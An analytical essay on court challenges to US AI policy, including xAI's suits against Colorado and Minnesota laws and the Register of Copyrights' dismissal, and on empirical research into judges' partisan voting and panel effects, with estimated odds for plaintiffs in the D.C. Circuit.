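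The Justice Department did less in Minnesota than in Colorado. It filed a statement of interest, a brief the government can submit in a case to which it is not a party. According to Constantin (2026), in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, the department took no side on the injunction, but it argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Even this filing is in tension with the White House's assurance, reported by ABC News, that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

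AI Challenge Watch, which tracks suits against state AI laws, summarizes Frank's reasons for the refusal in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested that it faced no urgent harm. Frank found no irreparable harm and held that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. His refusal had little to do with free speech, and he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

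The Eighth Circuit, the federal court of appeals that covers Minnesota, reached the opposite result four weeks later. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the law as on hold, although xAI had asked the district court only to stop the state from enforcing it against xAI. The law had been in force for two months.

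The judges did not explain their order, so it gives little indication of how the appeal will end. They may have thought xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, or they may have wanted to avoid heavy penalties while they considered the case. It is also unclear whether the Justice Department's statement influenced them. The statement had not persuaded Frank, and a California judge had already refused xAI an injunction against that state's law on disclosing AI training data. xAI has appealed that ruling too.

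### The dismissal of the Register of Copyrights

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, sued the administration after President Trump moved to dismiss her. He did so the day after her office released a report on AI training that questioned some developers' claims to a right to train on copyrighted works. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that this was the reason, and her main legal claim does not depend on his motive. By statute, the Librarian of Congress appoints the Register. The president had dismissed the Librarian two days before he moved to dismiss Perlmutter, and he then named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Perlmutter argued that Blanche's appointment was invalid and that the president had no power to remove her himself. The government replied that the Register must answer to the president because she exercises executive power, for instance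 by issuing regulations.

Perlmutter sued on May 22, 2025. In July a district judge refused her an injunction because she had not shown irreparable harm. A divided D.C. Circuit panel disagreed on September 10, more than three months after she sued, and let her return to work during her appeal. In the Minnesota case, too, appeals judges granted temporary relief that the trial judge had refused for lack of irreparable harm. A challenger who is refused relief on that ground may therefore still get it on appeal, but the challenged action remains in force for weeks or months in the meantime.

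The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order. In January 2026 the justices put off a decision until they had ruled in two other cases about the president's power to remove officials, and SCOTUSblog's *Interim Docket* still listed the request as pending that spring. The delay left the order in Perlmutter's favor in force. By contrast, in 2025 the Court had let the president keep members of the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission out of office while their cases continued. The justices may have treated her case differently because the Register works within the Library of Congress, which serves the legislature.

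### Cancelled grants, monitored posts and exported chips

Two disputes concern the government's use of AI rather than its policy toward AI. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued separately in New York that May. In July Judge Colleen McMahon blocked the cancellations for Authors Guild members, finding that the government had probably penalized them for their viewpoints, but she denied the associations' request for an injunction.

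The plaintiffs discovered the use of ChatGPT later, while gathering evidence. This may help show that nobody reviewed the grants carefully. But canceling a grant because of its viewpoint raises the same First Amendment problem whether a chatbot or a civil servant selects it, so the case is more informative about grants than about how judges treat AI.

In October 2025 the United Auto Workers and two other unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The unions allege that the departments use AI and other automated tools to search the social media posts of non-citizens lawfully in the country for views the administration dislikes. They also allege that union members have stopped speaking freely as a result. The government's strongest defense in suits like this is often that people who censor themselves out of fear have not suffered an injury that a court can remedy.

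The rules on exporting AI chips are very important commercially but hard to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a chipmaker cannot bring the usual claim that a rule is arbitrary and capricious. It could still argue that a rule was unconstitutional or plainly beyond the Commerce Department's powers, but both claims are harder to win. A company that needs export licenses from the department also has a reason not to sue it.

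### The outcomes by type of plaintiff

The table includes Anthropic's suits for comparison.

| Plaintiff | Challenged action | Federal government's role | First order in the plaintiff's favor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Developers* | | | | |
| Anthropic, in California | Government-wide ban and related measures | Defendant | 17 days | Won on most claims |
| Anthropic, in the D.C. Circuit | Exclusion from the military supply chain | Defendant | None | Lost; rehearing requested |
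| xAI | Colorado AI Act | Joined xAI's side | 18 days, by agreement | State replaced the law; no ruling on the claims |
| xAI | Minnesota nudification law | Filed a supporting statement | 67 days | Law blocked during appeal |
| *States* | | | | |
| None with a ruling | December 2025 executive order | – | – | – |
| *Civil society groups* | | | | |
| Authors Guild | Cancelled humanities grants | Defendant | About ten weeks | Preliminary injunction in July 2025 |
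| *Dismissed official* | | | | |
| Perlmutter | Removal from office | Defendant | 111 days | Back at work during appeal; government's stay request pending in spring 2026 |

In three of the four suits against the executive in this table, the plaintiff obtained at least temporary relief. Four suits are far too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they were a random sample of all such disputes, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19 to 99 percent. They are not random, because each plaintiff had a clear injury and good lawyers, and two of the suits came from the same company and the same dispute. The xAI suits don't add to the sample, because a court that blocks a state law at the Justice Department's urging is not checking the executive.

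States have sued the administration far more often over other subjects. The Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado* lists 80 suits that Weiser filed or joined between January 2025 and September 8, 2026, on matters such as federal funding, public health, education and elections. His office counts 45 as successful to date, 8 as unsuccessful and 27 as pending. The success rate is 85 percent excluding pending suits, but the office is counting its own wins, and the total may include some that a higher court could still reverse. Still, judges in these suits decide whether an agency stayed within its statute, explained itself or punished speech, just as they do in AI cases. There are too few AI suits to support reliable estimates, but these larger bodies of cases can supply them.

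## What judges' voting records show about ideology

Lawyers often assess a case by asking who appointed the judge. Scholars have tested this approach on hundreds of thousands of decisions, using the appointing president's party as a rough measure of a judge's ideology. In ordinary appeals, party predicts a modest difference in how judges rule. The difference is much larger in suits against the second Trump administration. In the district courts, that larger difference is mostly between Trump's appointees and all other judges, including other Republican appointees.

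### How a vote study works

Researchers choose a set of decisions, such as every published opinion from a certain period or every suit against one administration, and code each vote by a fixed rule. In general studies, they code votes by political direction, so a vote for a criminal defendant counts as liberal whatever the legal issue. In studies of a single administration, they record only whether the judge sided with the government. They then compare Republican and Democratic appointees, preferably within the same court and year, where the judges hear similar cases.

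How a study codes votes can change its results considerably. Klerman (2026), in *Are Trump Judges Different?*, studied votes on the administration's immigration policies. He counted a district judge as ruling against the government if the judge blocked any part of a policy. If an appeals panel unanimously narrowed that order but left part of it standing, he counted all three votes against the government. If the panel split, he counted the judges who wanted to narrow the order as siding with the government. Counting every vote to narrow an order as a vote for the government would produce a higher government success rate from the same rulings.

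### The gap in ordinary appeals

The best-known study is *Are Judges Political?* (2006), by Cass Sunstein, David Schkade, Lisa Ellman and Andres Sawicki. They coded 6,408 published decisions by three-judge panels, with 19,224 votes, in areas of law where they thought ideology might matter. Democratic appointees cast liberal votes about 52 percent of the time and Republican appointees about 40 percent. The gap was much wider in some subjects, such as affirmative action, but they found none in criminal appeals or in disputes over the taking of private property.

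In *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, Cohen (2025) studied about 640,000 circuit court decisions from 1985 to 2020, covering far more than the controversial subjects. She found that the political makeup of the panel was associated with outcomes in types of case that together account for about 90 percent of the total. In nearly every type of case, some share of outcomes varied with who was judging, though this doesn't mean that politics decided 90 percent of cases. Democratic appointees tended to favor the weaker party when one seemed weaker, and were more willing to reverse the lower court when the parties seemed equal.

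It is unclear how the first of these tendencies applies to AI. An immigrant facing deportation is plainly weaker than the government, but an AI developer with billions of dollars in revenue is a less sympathetic underdog.

Trump's first-term appointees are now numerous enough to study separately. *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler 2026) examines 32,771 panels that published decisions between 2017 and 2025, using a language model to code the ideological direction of each outcome. Panels of three Democratic appointees reached a conservative result about 46 percent of the time, and panels of three Republican appointees did so about 22 percentage points more often. Replacing another Republican president's appointee with one of Trump's made no detectable difference to the result.

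Trump's appointees were three to four percentage points more likely than other Republican appointees to vote conservatively when they sat with two Democratic appointees. They also wrote dissents in about 8 percent of those cases, compared with about 3 percent for other Republican appointees. A dissent doesn't change who wins, but it may help persuade the full court or the Supreme Court to take the case.

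### Votes on agency decisions, before and after *Loper Bright*

Challenges to AI policy usually concern an agency's decision, and scholars have studied judges' votes in such cases separately. In *Do Judges Make Regulatory Policy?*, Miles and Sunstein (2006) examined appeals court rulings from 1990 to 2004 on decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board, two agencies whose work divides the parties. Republican appointees were more willing than Democratic appointees to strike down liberal agency decisions and decisions made under Democratic administrations.

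*Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (2008) reported that Democratic appointees were significantly more likely to strike down conservative agency decisions than liberal ones, while Republican appointees showed the opposite pattern. Both patterns held when judges interpreted statutes and when they applied arbitrary-and-capricious review. They are hard to explain by saying that one party's judges simply defer more to the executive, because a judge who believed in deference would defer to agencies whether their decisions were liberal or conservative.

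Under *Chevron* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The rule helped agencies. In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, Barnett and Walker (2017) examined published appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that referred to *Chevron*. Agencies won about 77 percent of the time when the court applied *Chevron* and about 39 percent when it decided the question afresh. The whole difference can't be attributed to the rule, because judges had some freedom to choose which standard to apply and may have chosen *Chevron* when they already agreed with the agency.

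Using that collection of more than 1,300 decisions, Barnett, Boyd and Walker (2018), in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics*, found that *Chevron* had been "quite effective" at reducing partisan voting, although some partisan influence remained. Their conclusion is more optimistic than Miles and Sunstein's. One likely reason is that the later study covered agencies of every kind, including many whose work rarely makes the news. A high-profile dispute over AI and the military probably has more in common with the environmental and labor cases.

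In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they may no longer accept an agency's view just because the wording is ambiguous. They may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. Where Congress has left a choice to the agency, the court determines the limits of that choice and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Arbitrary-and-capricious review remains deferential.

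The change matters to the AI cases because many of them are disputes over what a statute means. If *Chevron* were still in force, the Department of War could at least have argued that its reading of "supply chain risk" should stand if it was reasonable. Conservatives had campaigned against *Chevron* for years, mostly with Democratic regulators in mind, but its end also deprives a Republican administration of that argument. The deference that both courts gave the Department on national security comes from a different line of cases, which *Loper Bright* did not overrule.

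Barnett and colleagues warned in 2018 that overruling *Chevron* could give partisanship a larger role in judges' decisions. No study on the scale of theirs appears to have measured partisan voting since the Supreme Court overruled it. Tallies of judges' votes in cases involving the current administration are a poor substitute, because they combine statutory questions with constitutional claims and with temporary orders that may depend mainly on harm.

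### Rulings on the second Trump administration

Journalists, advocacy groups and scholars have tallied judges' votes since January 2025. The most thorough tally is a New York Times analysis, *Trump's 'Superstar' Appellate Judges Have Voted 133 to 12 in His Favor* (Schwartz and Schartz, 2026). They followed about 900 lawsuits against administration policies through December 31, 2025, which produced more than 500 orders. They left out most cases that could help only one person or one company. For the appeals courts, they counted the votes in 156 rulings, including temporary stays and final decisions, and publicly recorded votes on en banc rehearing.

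*Trump's appeal court judges have backed him 92% of time* (prorevnews, 2026), a summary of the same analysis, reports a government success rate of 25 percent in the district courts and 51 percent in the courts of appeals.

Other tallies used different sets of cases:

- Democracy Docket's *Trump's Stunning Streak of Losses in Lower Courts* reports a count from May 2025 by Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford.
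- The Washington Times (2025) broke down lower-court rulings in July by the president who appointed the judge.
- The Daily Beast's *New Study Shows Shocking Extent of Trump Appointees' Loyalty* gives results from Court Accountability, an advocacy group critical of the administration, for 245 district court orders up to January 2026.
- Klerman counted votes from January 20 to August 24, 2025, but only on immigration and citizenship.

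The table shows how often judges sided with the government.

| Tally | Democratic appointees | Other Republican appointees | Trump appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| *District judges* | | | |
| Democracy Docket, May 2025 | 20% | 28%, including Trump's | – |
| The Daily Beast, January 2026 | 39% | 21% | 69% |
| Schwartz and Schartz, all of 2025 | – | – | 55% |
| *Appeals judges* | | | |
| Schwartz and Schartz, all of 2025 | 27% | 68% | 92% |
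| *Lower courts together* | | | |
| The Washington Times, July 2025 | Under 20% | About 15% (George W. Bush), 0 of 15 (Reagan) | 70% |
| Klerman, August 2025 | 21% | 29% | 58% |

In the district courts, judges appointed by Republican presidents before Trump have ruled against the administration about as often as Democratic appointees have, and more often in Court Accountability's count. In the appeals courts, however, pre-Trump Republican appointees voted for the government more than twice as often as Democratic appointees did, and Trump's appointees voted for it almost every time.

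Some of these figures rest on very few rulings. Klerman had only 19 lower-court votes by Trump appointees and 21 by other Republican appointees, so the gap between them narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Court Accountability's percentages imply about 40 orders in each of the two Republican groups, so the 69 percent could easily be off by 15 points in either direction. The Daily Beast doesn't explain how Court Accountability coded orders that gave each side something. The coding of those orders may be one reason the group's overall success rate for the government in district courts, 41 percent, is so much higher than the Times's 25 percent.

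The largest count, a Politico database described in beSpacific's *Explore the data*, covers more than 11,000 district court rulings on a single policy, the detention of immigrants. Over 10,000 went against the government, and even Trump's appointees ruled against it in more than two thirds of their cases. These rulings show that a weak enough legal position can lose before almost any district judge. But because they address much the same question, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands, and they give little indication of how judges would treat a policy on AI procurement.

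### Loyalty, legal philosophy or luck

Rubino (2026), in *How Trump's True Believer Judges Are Warping the Federal Courts*, argues that Trump chose judges for their willingness to expand his power. She points out that if ordinary conservatism explained their votes, older Republican appointees should vote in much the same way. Klerman offers a related theory, that younger judges may be "auditioning" for promotion. In his data, Trump's lower-court appointees aged 55 or under sided with the government in eight of ten votes (80 percent), and the older ones in three of nine (33 percent). The samples are small, and Klerman accepts that the older judges may simply hold different views.

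The administration's supporters have a simpler explanation. A White House spokeswoman told the Times that higher courts had upheld the president's policies "because they are lawful". Leonard Leo, who guided Trump's first-term choices of judges, said that judges who read the Constitution as creating a strong executive would naturally rule for him. O.H. Skinner, a former solicitor general of Arizona, said that an even split should not be treated as the neutral result because some of the lawsuits were weak. He noted that even Biden's appointees had sided with the administration in about a quarter of their votes.

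Skinner is right that a 92 percent success rate proves nothing by itself. But if the government deserved to win nearly every appeal, the Democratic appointees who voted against it 73 percent of the time were badly wrong, so the gap between the groups needs explaining either way. Votes under one president also can't separate loyalty to him from a sincere belief in presidential power. A better test would include the same judges' votes on President Biden's policies. Above the Law's *Rule by Lawsuit* (2025) reports that under both the Biden administration and the first Trump administration, most nationwide injunctions against the government came from judges appointed by the other party. That looks more like partisanship than a settled view of the presidency, although plaintiffs' choice of friendly courts would produce a similar pattern.

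Chance also affected the totals. According to The Contrarian's *Donald Trump Is Losing in Court*, three Trump appointees on the D.C. Circuit, Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Justin Walker, happened to sit on successive emergency panels in 2025. They voted for the administration 75 times and against it 3 times, casting more than half of all the favorable votes by Trump's appeals judges. Without them, the total falls from 133–12 to 58–9, or from 92 percent in favor to 87 percent. The three judges' panel assignments therefore raised the number of government wins much more than the rate at which Trump's appointees supported the government.

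The Contrarian also notes that the Times counted stays together with final rulings. On this point the breakdown supports the Times, because Trump's appointees sided with him in 88 percent of votes on stays pending appeal and 100 percent of votes on final rulings.

These results are harder to reconcile with Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler's finding that Trump's appointees barely differ from other Republican appointees. The two sets of cases overlap very little. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler studied published opinions, mostly about crime, civil rights and business, while much of the Times count consists of emergency orders on the president's most important policies. Both findings can be true if Trump's appointees vote like other Republican appointees in ordinary cases but are unusually favorable to the government when his agenda is at stake.

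A suit against executive AI policy could fall into either group. An obscure dispute over a broadband grant might draw little partisan attention. Anthropic's case began with a post by the president, so it was bound to attract attention, and its D.C. Circuit panel included both Katsas and Rao. The dissenter, Karen Henderson, is one of the older Republican appointees whose votes are harder to predict.

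### What the critics of vote counting say

Harry Edwards, a longtime D.C. Circuit judge, and Michael Livermore made the fullest case against this research in *Pitfalls of Empirical Studies That Attempt to Understand the Factors Affecting Appellate Decisionmaking* (2009). They argued that the governing law, the record and the judges' discussions with one another matter most in an appeal, and that researchers can't easily code any of them. Researchers who measure only political party and result will tend to attribute any pattern they find to party.

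Part of their complaint was about published opinions. Courts leave most routine decisions unpublished, and judges of both parties are most likely to agree in those cases, so a study limited to published opinions may exaggerate the role of ideology. This was a fair criticism of the early work, including *Are Judges Political?*, but it applies less to Cohen's study. Her 640,000 decisions over 36 years far exceed the roughly 380,000 published panel decisions that Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler counted for an entire century, so most of hers can't have been published opinions of that kind. She still found the association almost everywhere.

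Crude coding is harder to fix. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler repeated their analysis with six ways of deciding what counts as conservative. Their result for case outcomes held under all six, but the difference in individual votes largely disappeared under one. AI disputes fit these codes particularly badly. Many coders would call a vote for Anthropic conservative because it favors a business over the government, but also liberal because it opposes a Republican administration's national security policy. Counting votes simply as for or against the administration avoids that difficulty, but it treats a narrow procedural loss and a sweeping constitutional one as equal.

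A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, argued that Miles and Sunstein's method could show that Justice Stephen Breyer rarely overruled agencies, but not whether he was being modest or acting on an ideological belief in government by experts. Peter Strauss, an administrative law scholar, agreed that judges should not enact their personal politics, but thought the *Chevron* and *State Farm* doctrines set up a more reasonable relationship between courts and agencies than Miles and Sunstein suggested. In his view, an unavoidable problem shows up in the doctrines, but they may not cause it.

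Judges also point out that they usually agree. Between 2017 and 2025, appeals judges wrote about one dissent for every fourteen majority opinions. This low rate shows that judges on the same panel usually reached the same result, perhaps because one of them went along with colleagues, but not that a different panel would have reached it too. Panels with three Democratic appointees differ by 22 points from those with three Republican appointees, so panels do not all think alike.

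The critics are right that vote counts leave out most of what decides an ordinary case. That matters less for estimating a lawsuit's odds, because a forecaster can use the party of the president who appointed a judge as a predictor without knowing whether it predicts votes because of ideology, legal philosophy or ambition.

### What the gap means before anyone knows the judge

Courts usually assign a judge after the plaintiff files suit. At the time of filing, the plaintiff's chance of winning is therefore the average of the chances before each judge who might get the case, weighted by how likely that judge is to get it.

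Brookings' *Paucity of vacancies slows Trump's effort to reshape courts* (2026) put Democratic appointees at almost 60 percent of district judges in January 2026. Trump had appointed about a third of them, which leaves roughly 7 percent for other Republican presidents. Court Accountability's success rates, turned around to show the plaintiff's side, then give:

| Judge appointed by | Chance of drawing one | Plaintiff's success rate | Contribution to the average |
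|---|---|---|---|
| A Democratic president | 60% | 61% | 36.6 points |
| Trump | 33% | 31% | 10.2 points |
| Another Republican president | 7% | 79% | 5.5 points |
| **Any judge** | **100%** | | **About 52%** |

A plaintiff who doesn't know which judge will hear the case therefore has about an even chance. Drawing a Democratic appointee raises the estimate by only 9 points, because that was already the most likely assignment, while drawing a Trump appointee lowers it by 21 points.

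The plaintiffs in that tally actually won 59 percent of the time. Part of the difference probably arises because plaintiffs choose where to sue. The Times found that many challengers file in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, where appeals go to the First Circuit. That court has long had a large majority of Democratic appointees, and it ruled against the administration's policies 74 percent of the time in 2025. Semi-retired judges may account for some of the rest, since they still hear cases and earlier presidents appointed many of them.

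A plaintiff who sues directly in a court of appeals gets a less favorable mix of judges. The Senate Republican Leader's *While Democrats Ramp Up Their Attacks on the Supreme Court* (June 2026) described Republican appointees as "a solid majority" of circuit judges.

The reliability of the 52 percent figure depends on the tally used to calculate it, and tallies differ. The Times's figures imply that plaintiffs won about 75 percent of district court rulings in 2025, while Court Accountability's count puts the share at 59 percent. That 16-point gap is larger than the 9 points that knowing the judge is a Democratic appointee adds to a plaintiff's estimated chance of winning.

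## What random assignment of judges shows about panels

Republican and Democratic appointees may have different voting records because they heard different cases, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the judges caused it. A judge in Boston, for example, may rule against the government more often because stronger challenges reach Boston. The courts of appeals make it easier to separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the cases, because they form panels and assign cases largely without regard to who ought to win. Over many cases, panels of three Democratic appointees should hear appeals about as strong as those heard by panels of three Republican appointees in the same court at the same time, so if the results differ, the judges are the likely reason.

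Random assignment also lets researchers compare the same judge's votes on different panels. A Republican appointee may sit with two Democratic appointees one week and two Republican appointees the next. If judges vote differently in the two settings, there is a panel effect, meaning that a judge's vote depends partly on who else sits on the panel.

### How random the panels are

Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested whether judges are assigned to panels at random, as earlier researchers had assumed. They collected the calendars of all twelve regional circuits from September 2008 to August 2013, which contained more than 10,000 panels. For each circuit, they used a computer to draw random panels, choosing judges in proportion to how often each one sat there, and repeated this 100,000 times. They then compared the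 number of Republican appointees on the simulated and real panels.

In four circuits, including the D.C. Circuit, the partisan makeup of panels differed from the simulations by an amount that chance would produce less than one time in ten. Of the D.C. Circuit's 510 panels, 119 had exactly one Republican appointee, compared with an expected 103, and 240 had two, compared with an expected 261. The difference was much clearer in the Ninth Circuit, where 505 panels had no Republican appointee and the simulations predicted 442.

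If every circuit formed panels at random, twelve tests at that threshold should produce about one false alarm, and the chance of four or more would be under 3 percent. So some courts almost certainly did not form panels at random. But most of that evidence comes from the Ninth Circuit. Without it, the chance of three or more false alarms among the other eleven circuits is about 9 percent, so the evidence against the D.C. Circuit is weak. Even if the D.C. Circuit did depart from random assignment, the 16 extra panels with one Republican appointee were only 3 percent of the total.

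The likely causes are mundane scheduling practices, such as spacing out each judge's sittings, working around vacations and recusals, and giving semi-retired judges some choice of dates. According to *Are panels really random?* (2017), a post on an appellate law blog, Levy also interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators in five circuits, including the D.C. Circuit, and called strict randomness "a myth". In *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, she argues that courts can have valid reasons to depart from strict randomness.

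Chilton and Levy tested how courts group judges into panels, but the natural experiment depends mainly on how courts match cases to panels. A court that groups its judges by their vacation dates can still distribute the cases blindly. Non-random grouping therefore matters less to the experiment than to a plaintiff who wants to know the odds of getting a particular kind of panel.

### How much a colleague changes a vote

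Research on panel effects began with the D.C. Circuit. In *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* (1997), Revesz studied the court's environmental cases and concluded that ideology "significantly influences judicial decisionmaking" there. Harry Edwards, then the court's chief judge, disputed this. In *Congressional Influence on Judicial Behavior?* (2001), Revesz examined every case from 1970 to 1996 challenging a health-and-safety decision by one of twenty federal agencies. He again found ideological voting, but no statistically significant evidence that judges adjusted to changes in control of Congress or the presidency.

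Cross and Tiller (1998), in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, looked at what happened when the law pointed away from the result a panel probably wanted. They took the D.C. Circuit's opinions from 1991 to 1995 that applied *Chevron*, the former rule of deference to agencies. If an industry group was challenging the agency, they counted the agency's decision as liberal, and if an environmental group was challenging it, as conservative. They then measured how often panels deferred:

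| Panel | Agency's decision suited the majority's politics | Agency's decision went against them |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges from one party | 71% (10 of 14) | 33% (7 of 21) |
| Split two to one | 84% (37 of 44) | 62% (47 of 76) |

When the agency's decision went against the majority's politics, the presence of a single judge from the other party almost doubled the rate of deference, even though that judge could not outvote the majority. The difference is statistically significant, but the 33 percent rate for panels without such a judge is based on only 21 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 55 percent. *Chevron* also allowed courts to refuse deference when a statute was clear, so some of the refusals must have been correct.

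A much larger study reached a similar result outside the D.C. Circuit. Kastellec (2011), in *Hierarchical and Collegial Politics on the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, analyzed 2,100 published cases from 1986 to 2005, in subjects such as discrimination, labor and the environment. He estimated how often the two judges who made up a panel's partisan majority cast liberal votes, depending on the party of the third judge and of most judges on the full court:

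| Panel majority | Majority on the full court | Third judge from the same party | Third judge from the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Democratic | 62% | 52% |
| Democratic | Republican | 67% | 48% |
| Republican | Democratic | 35% | 35% |
| Republican | Republican | 27% | 34% |

Democratic majorities moved 10 to 19 points when a Republican appointee joined them, while Republican majorities moved 7 points at most in the reverse case. Panels of three Democratic appointees were about 40 points more likely to reach a liberal result than panels of three Republican appointees. That gap was about 22 points in Kastellec's later work with Sapiro-Gheiler. The 2011 figure is larger partly because Kastellec used only subjects in which earlier researchers had already found panel effects, so his 2011 figures exaggerate the effect of a colleague's party in an ordinary appeal.

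Fischman (2015), in *Interpreting Circuit Court Voting Patterns*, argued that researchers should measure how judges respond to their colleagues' votes rather than to their colleagues' characteristics. He reasoned that a judge sees how her colleagues intend to vote and has little reason to care which president appointed them. He reanalyzed 11 earlier studies and added three new datasets. In almost every type of case, each colleague's vote made a judge roughly 40 percentage points more likely to vote the same way. This influence accounted for nearly all the apparent effects of colleagues' party, race and gender.

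Suppose one possible colleague is 20 percentage points more likely than another to vote for the plaintiff. Replacing the less likely one with the more likely one would raise a judge's own probability of voting for the plaintiff by about 8 points, or 40 percent of 20. In a subject where Republican and Democratic appointees vote alike, replacing one with the other would have no effect, even though colleagues influence one another just as strongly.

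### Persuasion, reluctance to dissent and the threat of exposure

Judges tend to explain panel effects by persuasion. Edwards, quoted in Kim's *Deliberation and Strategy*, described work on a panel as "a process of dialogue, persuasion, and revision" that leads to better decisions. McCloud (2025) also argues that panel effects improve decisions, and considers how courts could strengthen them. Kim points out that such claims are hard to test when people can't agree on what makes one decision better than another. There is some evidence that discussion among like-minded judges has the opposite effect. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, an early article from the project behind *Are Judges Political?*, found that judges on one-party panels took more extreme positions.

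A simpler possibility is that judges dislike dissenting. A dissent takes work and can strain relations among people who will sit together for decades. The majority may also have to answer it, so two judges may compromise to get the third to join them. In *Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges* (2011), Fischman included these burdens in a model of votes on asylum appeals. The model fit the votes substantially better than one in which every judge voted for the result she preferred. The judges were unanimous in 95 percent of the cases, but he estimated that roughly half the cases could have come out differently before other panels.

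Cross and Tiller proposed a more strategic explanation. A lone judge whose position the law supports can act as a "whistleblower" by threatening to write a dissent that shows the full court or the Supreme Court how the majority departed from the law. If they are right, a lone judge should have influence mainly when a higher court is likely to agree with her.

Their own data fit the theory only partly. A lone judge made no significant difference when *Chevron* already supported the majority's preferred result. This suggests that she needs the law to support her position, although the comparison includes just 14 one-party panels. But Republican majorities in the early 1990s had little reason to fear that the conservative Supreme Court would reverse a conservative ruling, and they still often upheld liberal agency decisions when a Democratic appointee sat with them. Cross and Tiller concluded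 that much of the lone judge's influence may come from making her colleagues on the panel notice that they had skipped a step in the legal reasoning. This version of their theory is close to saying that she persuades them.

Kastellec separated the explanations more sharply by comparing panels according to whether the full circuit or the Supreme Court was likely to side with the judge in the minority. Between 1986 and 2005, a Democratic appointee in a circuit with a Republican majority could expect support from neither court, so a threat to expose her colleagues would have had no force. Yet her presence raised the share of liberal votes by her two Republican colleagues from 27 to 34 percent, so something within the panel must have influenced them. A Republican appointee had more influence over two Democratic appointees when the full circuit also had a Republican majority (19 points rather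 than 10), as the exposure theory predicts, but that extra influence was not statistically significant in one of Kastellec's alternative models.

Kim also found that both majority and minority judges voted differently depending on the full court's views. Kastellec reports that in Kim's results, a lone judge gained influence from a sympathetic full court but not from a sympathetic Supreme Court. Linkous and Tiller (2009) replied in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine* that Kim had left out legal doctrine, which in their theory is the source of the lone judge's leverage.

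Reluctance to dissent probably explains the largest share of colleagues' influence on a judge's vote. If persuasion or strategy were the main cause, that influence should vary with how open the legal question is and how closely a higher court is watching, but Fischman found it strikingly uniform. The threat of exposure by a lone dissenter also seems to have some effect when the full court leans that judge's way. Persuasion is the hardest to rule out because a judge who has changed her mind casts the same vote as one who has merely given in.

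The balance between these explanations matters to anyone suing over AI policy. If judges mainly want to avoid dissents, one sympathetic judge on a hostile panel can help a plaintiff even when no higher court would. But this depends on a custom of consensus that may be weakening. Larsen and Devins (2026) observe that appeals judges have traditionally valued consensus and written separate opinions mainly for one another and the litigants. They also describe a newer use of such opinions that increasingly makes headlines. A judge who wants a national audience has less reason to avoid dissenting, so her colleagues gain less by compromising with her. The higher rate of dissent among Trump's appointees when they sit with two Democratic appointees may be an early sign of this change.

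In the early studies, judges voted their convictions on abortion and the death penalty, and their colleagues on the panel had no measurable influence. The same might happen in a dispute over AI if it became a test of loyalty to the president.

### The draw in the D.C. Circuit

The D.C. Circuit has 11 active judges. Republican presidents appointed four of them (Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Justin Walker), and Democratic presidents appointed the other seven. Eleven judges can form 165 panels of three. If each panel is equally likely, the chance of a Republican-appointed majority is 46 in 165, or 28 percent.

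Kastellec's estimates for circuits with a Democratic majority can turn these odds into a rough forecast. The table treats a vote against the current administration as a liberal vote, and takes the rate at which the majority judges cast such votes as the plaintiff's chance of winning:

| Panel | Possible panels | Chance of drawing it | Plaintiff's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Democratic appointees | 35 | 21.2% | 62% |
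| Two Democratic, one Republican | 84 | 50.9% | 52% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 42 | 25.5% | 35% |
| Three Republican appointees | 4 | 2.4% | 35% |
| **Any panel** | **165** | **100%** | **About 49%** |

Before the court names the panel, the plaintiff has about an even chance of winning. A panel of three Democratic appointees would raise that estimate by 13 percentage points, and a majority of Republican appointees would lower it by 14. The most common panel, with two Democratic appointees and one Republican, hardly changes it.

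Kastellec's cases are old, and few of them resemble a fight over a presidential priority. The New York Times count for 2025 showed much wider gaps between judges. If each judge on the D.C. Circuit voted against the administration independently at the rates in that count (73 percent for Democratic appointees, 32 percent for Republican appointees from before Trump and 8 percent for Trump's), the plaintiff's chance before the draw would be 52 percent, almost the same as before. But it would then become

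- 82 percent with three Democratic appointees,
- 59 percent with two Democratic appointees and one Republican, and
- 18 percent with a Republican-appointed majority.

These figures are also rough, because research on panels shows that judges don't vote independently. Kastellec's narrower range is probably the better guide for an obscure dispute, and the wider one for a high-profile case.

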